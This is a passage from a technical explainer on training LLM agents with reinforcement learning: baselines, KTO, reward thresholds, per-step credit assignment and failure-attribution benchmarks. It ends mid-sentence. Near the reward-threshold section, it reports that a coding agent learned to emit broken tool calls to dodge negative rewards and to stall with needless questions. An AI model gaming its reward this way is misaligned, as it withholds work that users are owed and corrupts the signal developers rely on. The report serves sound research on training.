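Suppose the estimate is 0.70, $\eta$ is 1/8 and the agent fails. The advantage is −0.70, and the estimate falls to 0.61. If the agent passes on the next attempt, the advantage is +0.39. The advantage must be calculated with the estimate from before the attempt, because a baseline that included the attempt's own result would depend on the action and could bias the update.

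The average must also rely less on old attempts, because the agent changes during training. Xu and Ding give it a memory of 8 to 25 attempts, shorter when the agent has changed a lot since the task last came up. They run each task eight times before training to get a starting estimate. Without those runs, training was unstable at first and ended with a worse model.

An attempt can still contribute to training when every other attempt at the same task ended the same way. If the estimate $\hat v$ is 0.90 and the agent passes, the advantage is +0.10, which is small but usable. The method also picks tasks with a probability that depends on $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}$, the same factor that sets the size of a GRPO update, plus a small constant so that every task can still be picked.

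On five mathematics benchmarks, the running average raised accuracy by 3.4 points over GRPO when the model answered each problem 32 times and was scored on its most common answer. The gain was negligible for a user who gets only one answer, since the average accuracy of single answers was 56.0% with the running average and 55.7% with GRPO.

The speed advantage may matter more for agents. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. In Xu and Ding's simulation with 48 attempts running in parallel, collecting three complete groups of eight took 486 seconds, while collecting any 24 attempts took only 112. Taking whichever attempts finish first would fill the training data with short runs unless the slow ones are also included, an effect the simulation doesn't measure.

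Theoretical results are more favorable to the group average. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares it with having no baseline and with an "oracle" that knows the true expected reward, and includes a proof that GRPO has an oracle property. Under Xu and Ding's own formula, estimating the average from eight attempts increases the variance by only an eighth. The larger loss on very easy and very hard tasks comes from the groups without a signal.

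A running average doesn't solve the problem of live use, because it needs the same task to come back, and the shop owner's request arrives only once. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) uses a running average with rewards from −1 to +1, but it also trains on tasks that repeat. A developer could keep an average for each user or each type of request, which would correct for a demanding user or a hard category but not for an unusually hard request.

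### When the label already contains a baseline

A person's label can arguably be used directly as the advantage, because people may approve of an action when it was better than they had come to expect. If so, they have already subtracted a baseline. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* and built a training method, COACH, on it.

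In one experiment, online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, they moved a slider between punishment and reward, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took a safe but long route, and some took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the safe but long route.

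| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the first step of the third round |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the long route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that the others criticized. A fixed reward for each action could not produce that pattern. But the results don't match a pure advantage either, because when a dog that always takes the long route takes it again, the advantage is zero, and people gave that choice −18.3. They seem to have judged the dog partly against its past behavior and partly against the route they wanted.

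COACH puts the feedback $f$ where the policy gradient has the advantage:

$$
\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)
$$

One of its developers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. A comparison with an older method, TAMER, shows why the interpretation of a label matters. TAMER treats feedback as an estimate of how much an action is worth. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and later gave it a single reward for staying still. One reward was less than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action.

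*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applied the rule with feedback of −1, 0 or +1, the same substitution that OpenClaw-RL makes. With so few values, the feedback sets the direction of an update but has little effect on its size. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges, but the proof covers only feedback that exactly equals the advantage of each action. A click at the end of a ten-step run does not meet that condition.

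Using the label directly as the advantage ($A = r$) is easier to defend when labels come from people than when they come from tests. A regular user may stop clicking thumbs-up for work that once seemed impressive, but a test keeps passing correct fixes. Subtracting an average does no systematic harm in either case. If the labels really are advantages, their average is already zero for the current policy.

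### Training on stored labels

The methods so far train a model on responses that it, or a very recent version of it, has just written. A developer may instead have a year's worth of rated responses in a log. KTO is designed to train on such a log, without generating new responses for people to rate.

KTO compares the model in training with a fixed reference model. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

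$$
u = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\right)
$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely the response has become, and $z_0$ is the average shift of that kind over the model's responses, measured as a KL divergence. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, *SLIME* (2026) gives the quantity that KTO minimizes as

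$$
\begin{cases}
\lambda_D\,\big(1 - \sigma(u)\big) & \text{for a good response}\\
\lambda_U\,\sigma(u) & \text{for a bad response}
\end{cases}
$$

Training therefore raises $u$ for good responses and lowers it for bad ones. With $z_0$ held constant, the strength of this push is $\lambda\beta\,\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. It is greatest at $u = 0$ and falls to 42% of the maximum at $u = \pm 2$ and 7% at $u = \pm 4$. The push in KTO thus weakens gradually, rather than stopping at a fixed limit as it does in PPO.

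KTO also does little to correct a bad response that has become far more likely than it was under the reference model. This gives some protection against wrong labels, because the responses that conflict most with the rest of the data get the least weight, but real errors that are hard to correct could also get too little weight. Every token in a response gets the same push, because the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

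The formula comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In their data, a typical person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents KTO as a method in which a thumbs-down should count for more than a thumbs-up, but the default weights it lists are both 1, and the developer decides whether to make them unequal. It also describes $z_0$ as a running baseline. Unlike a baseline in GRPO, which estimates how often the agent succeeds, $z_0$ tracks how far the model has moved and contains no information about approval.

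The weights on the two labels are useful when one label is much rarer than the other. *KTO* reports that its method matched DPO, the standard method for training on pairs of responses, even after the researchers removed up to 90% of the good examples. This suggests that the method can work for products that mostly collect complaints.

The same paper includes a test of something close to $A = r$. The researchers trained seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on stored responses, using PPO's clipped objective and rewards of +1 and −1. This did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. That result is weaker than it sounds, because none of the methods improved much on ordinary fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so there was little room for their results to differ. Training with these rewards was also unstable and sensitive to its settings.

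Researchers later adapted KTO to other kinds of model. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to models that produce text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of writing one token after another. As before, stored labels are plentiful, but they reflect the mistakes of the model that wrote the responses, and a newer model may make different ones.

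### What happens to the alternatives

A thumbs-up and a thumbs-down have opposite signs, but their effects are not exact opposites. Suppose that in step 6 of the shop run the agent could move the end date in `dates.py`, correct the comparison in `sales.py`, or ask the owner a question. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each option as a single token and apply one large update to the scores from which the model computes its probabilities.

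| Option | Before | After a thumbs-up for moving the date | After a thumbs-down for moving the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the end date | 60% | 74% | 44% |
| Correct the comparison | 30% | 18% | 44% |
| Ask the owner | 10% | 7% | 12% |

The thumbs-up concentrates probability on an option the agent has tried, while the thumbs-down moves probability away from one, almost entirely to the option that was already the next most likely. In this example, that option is the right fix. If it had been another bad edit, the thumbs-down would have made that edit more likely.

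Repeated updates also behave differently for the two labels, because each update changes the chosen token's score in proportion to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. Thumbs-up updates therefore shrink as the token's probability approaches 1. Thumbs-down updates start small if the model is confident in its mistake, grow as the token becomes unlikely, and would keep lowering the score long after the model had stopped using the token. The lower clipping limit and the KL penalty therefore matter more for negative labels. In a real LLM, the scores don't change independently, so a strong update against one response can also affect similar wording elsewhere.

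The balance between upward and downward pushes depends on how the software computes the advantage. In a GRPO group, the upward pushes on passing attempts and the downward pushes on failing ones are always equal in total size. If the advantage is just the reward ($A = r$) and the approval rate is 90%, there are nine upward pushes for each downward one, so training mainly reinforces what the agent already does.

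### How reward values set a threshold for acting

GRPO rescales the numbers that a developer assigns to good and bad results, so their values make no difference unless the agent can also do nothing, in which case they matter a great deal. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they trained it on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions.

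In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$
0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25
$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A model that maximizes reward will therefore show suggestions above that threshold and hold back the rest, without anyone having trained it to state a probability. More generally, if success earns $a$, failure costs $b$ and holding back earns 0, acting pays when

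$$
p > \frac{b}{a+b}
$$

With labels of +1 for success and −1 for failure, the threshold for taking an action is a 50% chance that it is right. If an action should go ahead only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, the penalty for failure has to be nine times the reward for success.

Cursor's actual reward also depends on other factors, such as the length of a suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the ones that disappeared were mostly unwanted. Cursor could train this way because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and the company can release a new version and collect reactions to it within two hours.

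By the same arithmetic, a reward can set a threshold for submitting an answer that nobody chose. Suppose a pass-or-fail test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, including an honest admission that the agent is stuck. A failed attempt then earns the same reward as that admission, so the threshold is zero, and an agent that maximizes this reward will always submit something.

Click rates can also shift the threshold. In the earlier example, 1% of satisfied users clicked thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied users clicked thumbs-down. If both silence and declining a task give a reward of 0, accepting the task has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of satisfying the user is above 0.05/0.06, or about 83%. A developer who wanted a threshold of 50% would have to give each thumbs-up five times the weight of a thumbs-down.

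A model can also learn to use a neutral option to avoid a negative label. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor found that its coding agent, Composer, had learned to produce broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

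## Why one label does not show which step failed

Training applies the same advantage to every token in the run, whether it comes from one click or from a group of eight attempts. With a simple model of an agent's mistakes, we can calculate how many of the steps penalized by a thumbs-down were correct.

### Ten steps with a 5% error rate

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each step goes wrong with probability 0.05 regardless of the others, and any mistake fails the run. The chance of success is then

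$$
0.95^{10} \approx 0.599
$$

A run contains 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 faulty steps on average. All faulty steps occur in the 40.1% of runs that fail, so a failed run contains, on average, 0.5 / 0.401 ≈ 1.25 faulty steps and 8.75 correct ones. In 79% of failed runs, only one step is wrong.

After a failure, the chance that a particular step was faulty, say step 6, is

$$
P(\text{step 6 faulty} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{step 6 faulty})}{P(\text{fail})} = \frac{0.05}{0.401} \approx 12.5\%
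$$

A developer who blamed step 6 would be wrong seven times out of eight.

The same division applies to every step, so learning that the run failed multiplies each step's probability of error by 2.5 and leaves the ranking of the steps unchanged. If edits go wrong more often than searches, an edit is more likely than a search to be wrong after a thumbs-down, but that was already true before the label. This holds even if the mistakes are not independent, as long as any mistake fails the run.

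Independence is a poor assumption for some tasks. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) chained grade-school mathematics problems so that each answer was needed for the next problem. A small model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved only 20.1%. According to the paper, this is because long chains need extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Long runs can therefore fail much more often than the error rate on single steps suggests.

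### The information in a label

A label with two possible values contains at most one bit of information. In the ten-step model it contains 0.97 bits, because passes and fails are not quite equally common. Identifying which of ten equally likely steps failed takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

Even that comparison overstates how much the label helps, because the label's one bit is about whether the run contained a mistake at all. If exactly one of the ten steps was wrong, the label leaves them all equally likely to be that step, so it supplies none of the 3.3 bits. On average, it supplies 0.07 bits about any particular step.

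| Steps in the run | Runs that succeed | Correct steps in a failed run | Chance that a given step was faulty, after a failure | Bits in the label | Bits needed to pick out one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 100% | 0.29 | 0 |
| 10 | 60% | 8.75 | 12.5% | 0.97 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 21% | 28.1 | 6.4% | 0.75 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 3.8% | 60.7 | 5.2% | 0.23 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95.0 | 5.03% | 0.05 | 6.6 |

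The first row is the chatbot case, which has only one step, so a thumbs-down on the result is also a thumbs-down on that step. At 64 steps, the average length in the SWE-bench setup that Zhang cites, the developer already expected failure, so a thumbs-down raises the probability that any given step was wrong only from 5% to 5.2%.

### Correct steps pushed down and faulty steps pushed up

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the baseline in the ten-step model is 0.599, so every step of a successful run gets an advantage of +0.401 and every step of a failed run gets −0.599. In 1,000 runs the agent takes 10,000 steps, 500 of them faulty. Training makes every step in the 401 failed runs less likely. Those steps include all 500 faulty ones and about 3,500 correct ones, so 88% of the penalized steps were correct.

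The opposite error, in which training reinforces a faulty step, can happen only when a run succeeds despite a mistake, for instance when an agent deletes the wrong file and later restores it from a backup. Suppose the agent has an even chance of repairing each mistake. The success rate rises to 78%, but 23% of the successful runs now contain at least one faulty step.

A run in which only step 6 goes wrong shows what an accurate update would look like. Each correct step slightly raises the chance of success, because one fewer step remains that could fail.

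| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Change made by the step | Advantage that training applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.630 | +0.032 | −0.599 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.663 | +0.033 | −0.599 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.698 | +0.035 | −0.599 |
| 4 | 0.698 | 0.735 | +0.037 | −0.599 |
| 5 | 0.735 | 0.774 | +0.039 | −0.599 |
| 6 | 0.774 | 0 | −0.774 | −0.599 |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.599 |

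The fourth column shows the advantage each step should receive. Training gives five steps an advantage with the wrong sign, penalizes four that made no difference, and penalizes the one real mistake too lightly. A developer can't determine the correct advantages from the label, and estimating them usually means running the task again from a saved state.

### Why training can still work

The changes in the table add up to −0.599, the advantage of the whole run. This is no coincidence. If $v_t$ is the chance of success after step $t$, and $v_0$ is the chance at the start, then

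$$
r - v_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{10} (v_t - v_{t-1})
$$

The update for step 6 multiplies its gradient by this whole sum. One term in the sum is the change that step 6 made, and the other nine are changes that other steps made. Over many runs, those nine average out to zero:

- The changes from steps 1 to 5 are already settled when the agent chooses step 6, so their effect averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline's does.
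- The changes from steps 7 to 10 average to zero whatever the agent did in step 6, because $v_6$ already takes into account everything likely to follow.

On average, then, the update to each step reflects that step's own effect on the chance of success, so it points the right way. Suppose the agent can start by reading the bug report or by searching the code, and the order makes no difference. Either choice gets +0.401 in 59.9% of runs and −0.599 in the rest, which averages to zero. A correct first step leads to success 63.0% of the time and gets an average push of +0.032, while a faulty one always gets −0.599.

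It can take many runs for the average to become clear. The pushes on a correct first step vary with a standard deviation of 0.48, about 15 times their average, so the agent would have to take that step in about 940 runs for the average to be two standard errors above zero. In a batch of 16 runs, a choice that makes no difference typically still gets an average push of about 0.12 in one direction or the other, four times the average push on a correct step.

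### How the noise grows with the length of a run

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient of a long response to a random walk. The gradient is a sum of one term per token, and the terms point in partly unrelated directions. After $T$ terms, the typical distance from the starting point is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ and the variance to $T$. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also derives a variance that grows approximately in proportion to the length of the run.

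Zhang estimates from this kind of growth that when one pass-or-fail reward covers 100 turns, each action's signal is about a hundred times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. We can check this estimate with the sum above. Its terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the label. If 100 steps matter about equally, a step's own change accounts for 1% of the variance in the number that multiplies its gradient, and the rest comes from the other 99 steps.

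The hundredfold figure is therefore about right for the ratio of variances, and so for roughly how many times more runs a developer needs to reach the same certainty. It is too high for the size of the noise, which grows by a factor of √100 = 10 relative to the signal.

Zhang's estimate also leaves out the success rate. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a model where every step must be right, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio (its squared mean divided by its variance) scales with the number of runs times the success rate. If the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, the number of runs must grow exponentially to keep the same ratio. With a 5% error rate per step, an agent would complete a 100-step task about once in 170 attempts.

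GRPO's baseline can add to the noise because it is the success rate from the start of the task, and GRPO subtracts it at every step even though the agent's chance of success changes along the way. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Outcomes to Actions* that the extra variance is proportional to the square of the gap between the baseline and the ideal one. When they trained an agent to answer questions with a search tool, the gap could become much larger as they allowed more turns, because the chance of a correct answer depends heavily on whether each search succeeds. In extreme cases, a fixed baseline is worse than none, as in the failed run above. The chance of success there is zero after step 6, so a baseline of zero would not have penalized steps 7 to 10, but the fixed baseline of 0.599 penalizes all four.

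Changes to the training method can remove some of this noise without new labels. Li and colleagues replaced the single baseline with one that varies along the response and gives more weight to responses whose gradients have been large up to that point. With four responses per task, their method matched ordinary training with 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. *Agentic ESOpt* instead uses evolution strategies. It makes one random change to the model's weights for each whole run, then moves the weights toward changes that score well. This calculation has no sum over steps, which removes that source of noise, but long tasks can still be harder to learn because the scores become sparser.

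### When the record leaves something out

In some cases, even an unlimited number of labeled runs isn't enough to show which step failed. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden fact, true half the time, determines what the agent does.

Suppose an agent updating a website can either clear the site's cache first or leave it alone. The agent sees a screenshot with a warning light, which is on half the time, but the log stores only text. The agent clears the cache exactly when the light is on, and every run succeeds. Both actions therefore have a perfect record in the log, but the log doesn't include what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite.

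| Warning light (not in the log) | What the agent did | Result | Opposite action in world A | Opposite action in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Cleared the cache | Success | Failure | Success |
| Off | Left it alone | Success | Success | Failure |

In world A, clearing the cache always works and leaving it alone works half the time, so clearing raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. In world B, clearing lowers it by 50 points. The two worlds produce identical logs, so no calculation based on the text, actions and outcomes can determine whether clearing the cache helps or hurts.

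The averaging argument still holds in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the software has the exact input that the model saw, and the model's choice is random given that input. Hidden facts can then influence the result but not the choice, so they average out. The problem arises when a developer tries to assign blame from a log that omits something the agent reacted to, such as an image or a memory file. Zhang notes that comparing logged actions is valid only if two conditions hold. Among cases with the same recorded situation, the choice of action must be unrelated to how each action would have turned out, and the agent must sometimes take each action.

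### The echo trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on four simple tasks. The reward covered the whole run of up to five turns. In Bandit, the model chooses between two slot machines with symbolic names. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes around a grid and can get them permanently stuck. In Frozen Lake, it walks across slippery ice. WebShop is a simulated online store.

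Performance on the first three tasks improved early in training but often collapsed later. On Bandit, early responses contained varied reasoning about what the machines' names might mean, while late ones repeated the same phrases. The researchers call this pattern the "echo trap". One warning sign is a drop in the spread of rewards between runs. On Frozen Lake with PPO, this spread fell sharply at training step 40, when performance was close to its best, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Gradients spiked at about the same time, after which the model rarely recovered.

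Zhang cites the echo trap as evidence that credit for whole runs is too noisy for an agent to separate productive actions from redundant ones. But the experiments don't isolate that cause. Bandit takes a single turn, so credit can't go to the wrong turn, yet training on it still collapsed. Training also collapsed with PPO, which used a second model, called a critic, to estimate a separate advantage for each token. The critic delayed the collapse on Bandit and Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake. On WebShop, where the model already did well before training, neither method collapsed.

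Wang and colleagues also made training more stable without judging individual steps, by keeping only the tasks on which the model's results varied most from run to run. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the runs extended stable training from 100 training steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. This suggests that the echo trap has at least as much to do with a weak overall signal as with blaming the wrong step.

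*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, supports that reading. It sorted tasks into six groups by how much the rewards varied between attempts, and measured what drove the updates in each group. The part of the gradient that came from the reward shrank as the rewards became more alike, while the part that came from the KL penalty and from a bonus for varied output stayed the same in every group. When all attempts at a task end the same way, the update therefore comes almost entirely from the penalty and the bonus, which have nothing to do with the task, although the GRPO formula alone would suggest that the update is zero.

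Under that pressure, the models' reasoning came to vary from one attempt to the next but hardly depend on the task. The researchers call this template collapse, and they test for it by checking whether the model itself can match a piece of reasoning to the task that produced it. With 64 tasks to choose from, accuracy would fall to 1 in 64 under complete collapse. A related measure of how much the reasoning depended on the task correlated with final performance at +0.39. The usual measure, which tracks only how varied the output is, had a slightly negative correlation.

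### What else outcome-only training does to steps

Outcome labels can also reinforce bad reasoning. *RAGEN* includes examples in which the model described the state of the game incorrectly but still acted successfully and earned a high reward. Wang and colleagues give no count of such cases, but they found that the average length of what the models wrote before acting on Sokoban fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps.

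Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse. A version of the model trained without written reasoning did about as well on Sokoban, with a success rate of 20.7% against 21.5%, and did better on a variant with new symbols. But on Bandit, leaving out the reasoning reduced success from 100% to 81%. A reward based only on results does not penalize inaccurate reasoning when the actions still succeed.

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent could gain from less uniform credit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO, and again with an extra term that gave more credit to steps that looked important once the model had seen the successful result. With the extra term, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

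These gains must come mainly from separating the important steps in successful runs from the unimportant ones, not from finding mistakes in failed runs. The extra term multiplies a step's importance by the reward, so if a failed run earns zero, all of its steps get the same value. The term also never penalizes a step in a successful run. The gains therefore suggest that uniform credit makes training less effective even when nothing went wrong.

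Motwani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on their chained problems and found that longer tasks bring a different difficulty. Every version in the table learned only from whether the final answer was right.

| Training | Single problems solved | Chains of five solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 3.6% |
| Only chains of five | 82.7% | 1.5% |
| A random mixture of lengths | 82.8% | 0.0% |
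| One problem, then chains of two, three, four and five | 86.0% | 9.8% |

Training only on the longest chains failed because the model almost never earned a reward. Gradually increasing the length nearly tripled its success rate, using the same kind of label. By the time the model reached chains of five, it could already do most of the earlier steps, so a failure was more likely to come from the newest one. A developer who controls the tasks can thus make a crude label more informative, but one who relies on users' requests can't choose how long they are.

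### Are step labels necessary in theory?

Some theoretical results are more encouraging about outcome labels than the noise calculations are. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie consider a developer who has a fixed collection of runs, each with only a total score. The developer fits a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that the rewards in each run add up as closely as possible to that run's total score. Any method that needs step rewards can then use this function.

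They prove that with high probability, the error in predicting how well a new policy will do is at most proportional to

$$
H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}
$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of labeled runs, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage, the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any situation more often than the policy that produced the data. For a given accuracy, the number of runs in the bound grows with the cube of $H$, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000. This is still much slower than exponential growth. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels work better in practice, the cause is probably the training algorithms and not a lack of information in outcome labels.

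The proof depends on runs that pass through the same situation. For example, many runs may reach the point where the agent has reproduced a bug but edited nothing. If what follows depends only on that situation, the developer can compare the later parts of those runs even if their earlier parts were very different. Together, the labels on many runs can then provide information that no single label contains.

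LLM agents fit the assumptions only in part:

| Assumption | How an LLM agent compares |
|---|---|
| The data cover the actions that a better agent would take | Reasonable for tasks the agent already solves sometimes |
| Different runs pass through the same situations | Rare if a situation is defined by all the text so far |
| The score is a sum of step rewards | A pass-or-fail result fits only if the situation includes any earlier fatal mistake |
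| The correct reward function is among the candidates | Hard to check |
| The runs were collected in advance | True of stored logs, but not of training on fresh runs |

The second assumption is the most doubtful. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each new token is added to the context, the last situation contains the whole run, so covering every situation means covering every complete run. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the right action at each of ten steps. The new policy is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to produce a run with all ten right actions, and $C$ is at least that large.

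Because of the first assumption, the theorem is compatible with the failure of training on long chains alone. If the old policy completes a task once in 170 attempts, $C$ is at least 170 for a policy that always completes it, and $C$ grows exponentially if success becomes exponentially rarer. The theorem limits how much is lost by having only one label per run, but it doesn't make up for data with almost no good runs.

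For fresh runs, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels under a similar coverage condition. Learning from outcome labels takes roughly $H$ times as many runs as a standard method with step rewards. But they also constructed two-step problems, with rewards that depend on $d$ features, where the number of runs needed grows exponentially with $d$ for outcome labels and only with $d^2$ for step rewards. Outcome labels may therefore not be enough even when runs are short.

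Even where the favorable theorem applies, it concerns choosing a good policy, not finding the faulty step. Jia and colleagues point out that large errors in the rewards estimated for individual steps can nearly cancel in a run's total if they have opposite signs. Suppose the agent in the shop example always opens `dates.py` immediately before making the bad edit, and never opens it otherwise. A reward function that penalizes opening the file then fits every label exactly as well as one that penalizes the edit, however many runs the developer collects.

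## Finding the failed step by reading the record of a run

A developer who receives a thumbs-down usually has the record of the run, which includes the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the step in that record that caused the failure. Someone who read the shop agent's record and knew how the invoices worked could pick out step 6. But a person can't read 64 turns for every complaint, so researchers have tested how well language models can find the failed step.

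Most of them look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it with an imagined second run. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that would result if the agent had acted correctly at step $t$ and continued from there, and let $Z$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The decisive error is then

$$
t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\,\}
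$$

In the shop run, $t^* = 6$. Running all the tests in step 8 would also have rescued the run, but step 6 came first.

### The Who&When benchmark

The first benchmark for finding the failed step, Who&When, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, and for each one experts marked the decisive error and the agent that made it. The runs come from multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents with different roles, such as planning or searching the web, work on one task. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of test questions for general-purpose assistants.

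*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's two parts. The 126 "algorithm-generated" runs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents automatically, and have at most ten turns. The 58 "hand-crafted" runs come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed. They average 52 turns, and the longest has 130.

Who&When came with three ways of prompting a model to find the error:

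- **All-at-Once:** the model reads the whole record and names a step.
- **Step-by-Step:** the model reads one step at a time and decides whether the error has occurred yet.
- **Binary Search:** the model decides which half of the record contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

Answers are scored on agent accuracy, the share of runs in which the model identifies the agent at fault, and step accuracy, the share in which it identifies the exact step. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran all three methods with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without giving it the correct answer to the task.

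| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 53.4% | 14.8% | 59.8% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-Step | 30.2% | 20.6% | 49.4% | 13.8% |
| Binary Search | 58.7% | 22.2% | 12.6% | 4.6% |
| Random step | – | 12.1% | – | 5.1% |

The short runs are the algorithm-generated ones, and the long runs are the hand-crafted ones. On the long runs, All-at-Once identified the right agent in 60% of cases but the right step in only 7%, barely better than random guessing. Agent accuracy doesn't help the shop owner, whose system has only one agent, so any answer would score 100%.

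### Newer models and fuller records

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several recent commercial models directly.

| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
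| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

These percentages fit a test on 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the gap between the best and worst model on long runs is only four runs. That is too small to rank the models, but the table shows that older results understate what a model can now do with a simple prompt. Even the best model named the wrong step in nearly half of the short runs and about 60% of the long ones. Zheng and colleagues say the commercial models only modestly outperform small open-weight ones on the long runs. That seems to understate the difference, because the small models in the same table scored between 0% and 11%.

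Some of the remaining errors come from gaps in the record. Who&When stores what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from such a log. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-agent, with a full record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and system design.

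Their best method that only read the record used a model that could search it and look up details as needed. It identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, agent accuracy fell to 54% and step accuracy to 17%, a much larger drop proportionally for steps than for agents.

The 30.3% step accuracy also depends on the correct answer to the task, which Chen and colleagues gave to the model. Step accuracy was 26.1% without that answer, which a developer who has only a thumbs-down would also lack.

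### Why later steps look worse

A mistake early in a run can make everything after it look bad, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination. In one run from Who&When, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover in the following steps also went wrong. A wrong argument in a tool call may look plausible, while the error messages and failed retries it causes are easy to spot. A reader who scores each step separately may therefore blame the last retry.

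If training penalized only the step that such a reader named, the mistaken penalties would tend to fall on late steps, and training on more runs would not correct this bias.

To avoid this, a reader can work out which steps relied on which earlier ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many films appeared in two rankings. At step 12, an agent retrieved a correct table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent misread the table and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten, so the count at step 19 was wrong. A reader who traces the count back from step 19 to step 16, then compares step 16 with the table, can see that the mistake began at step 16.

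Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, turned this kind of tracing into a search:

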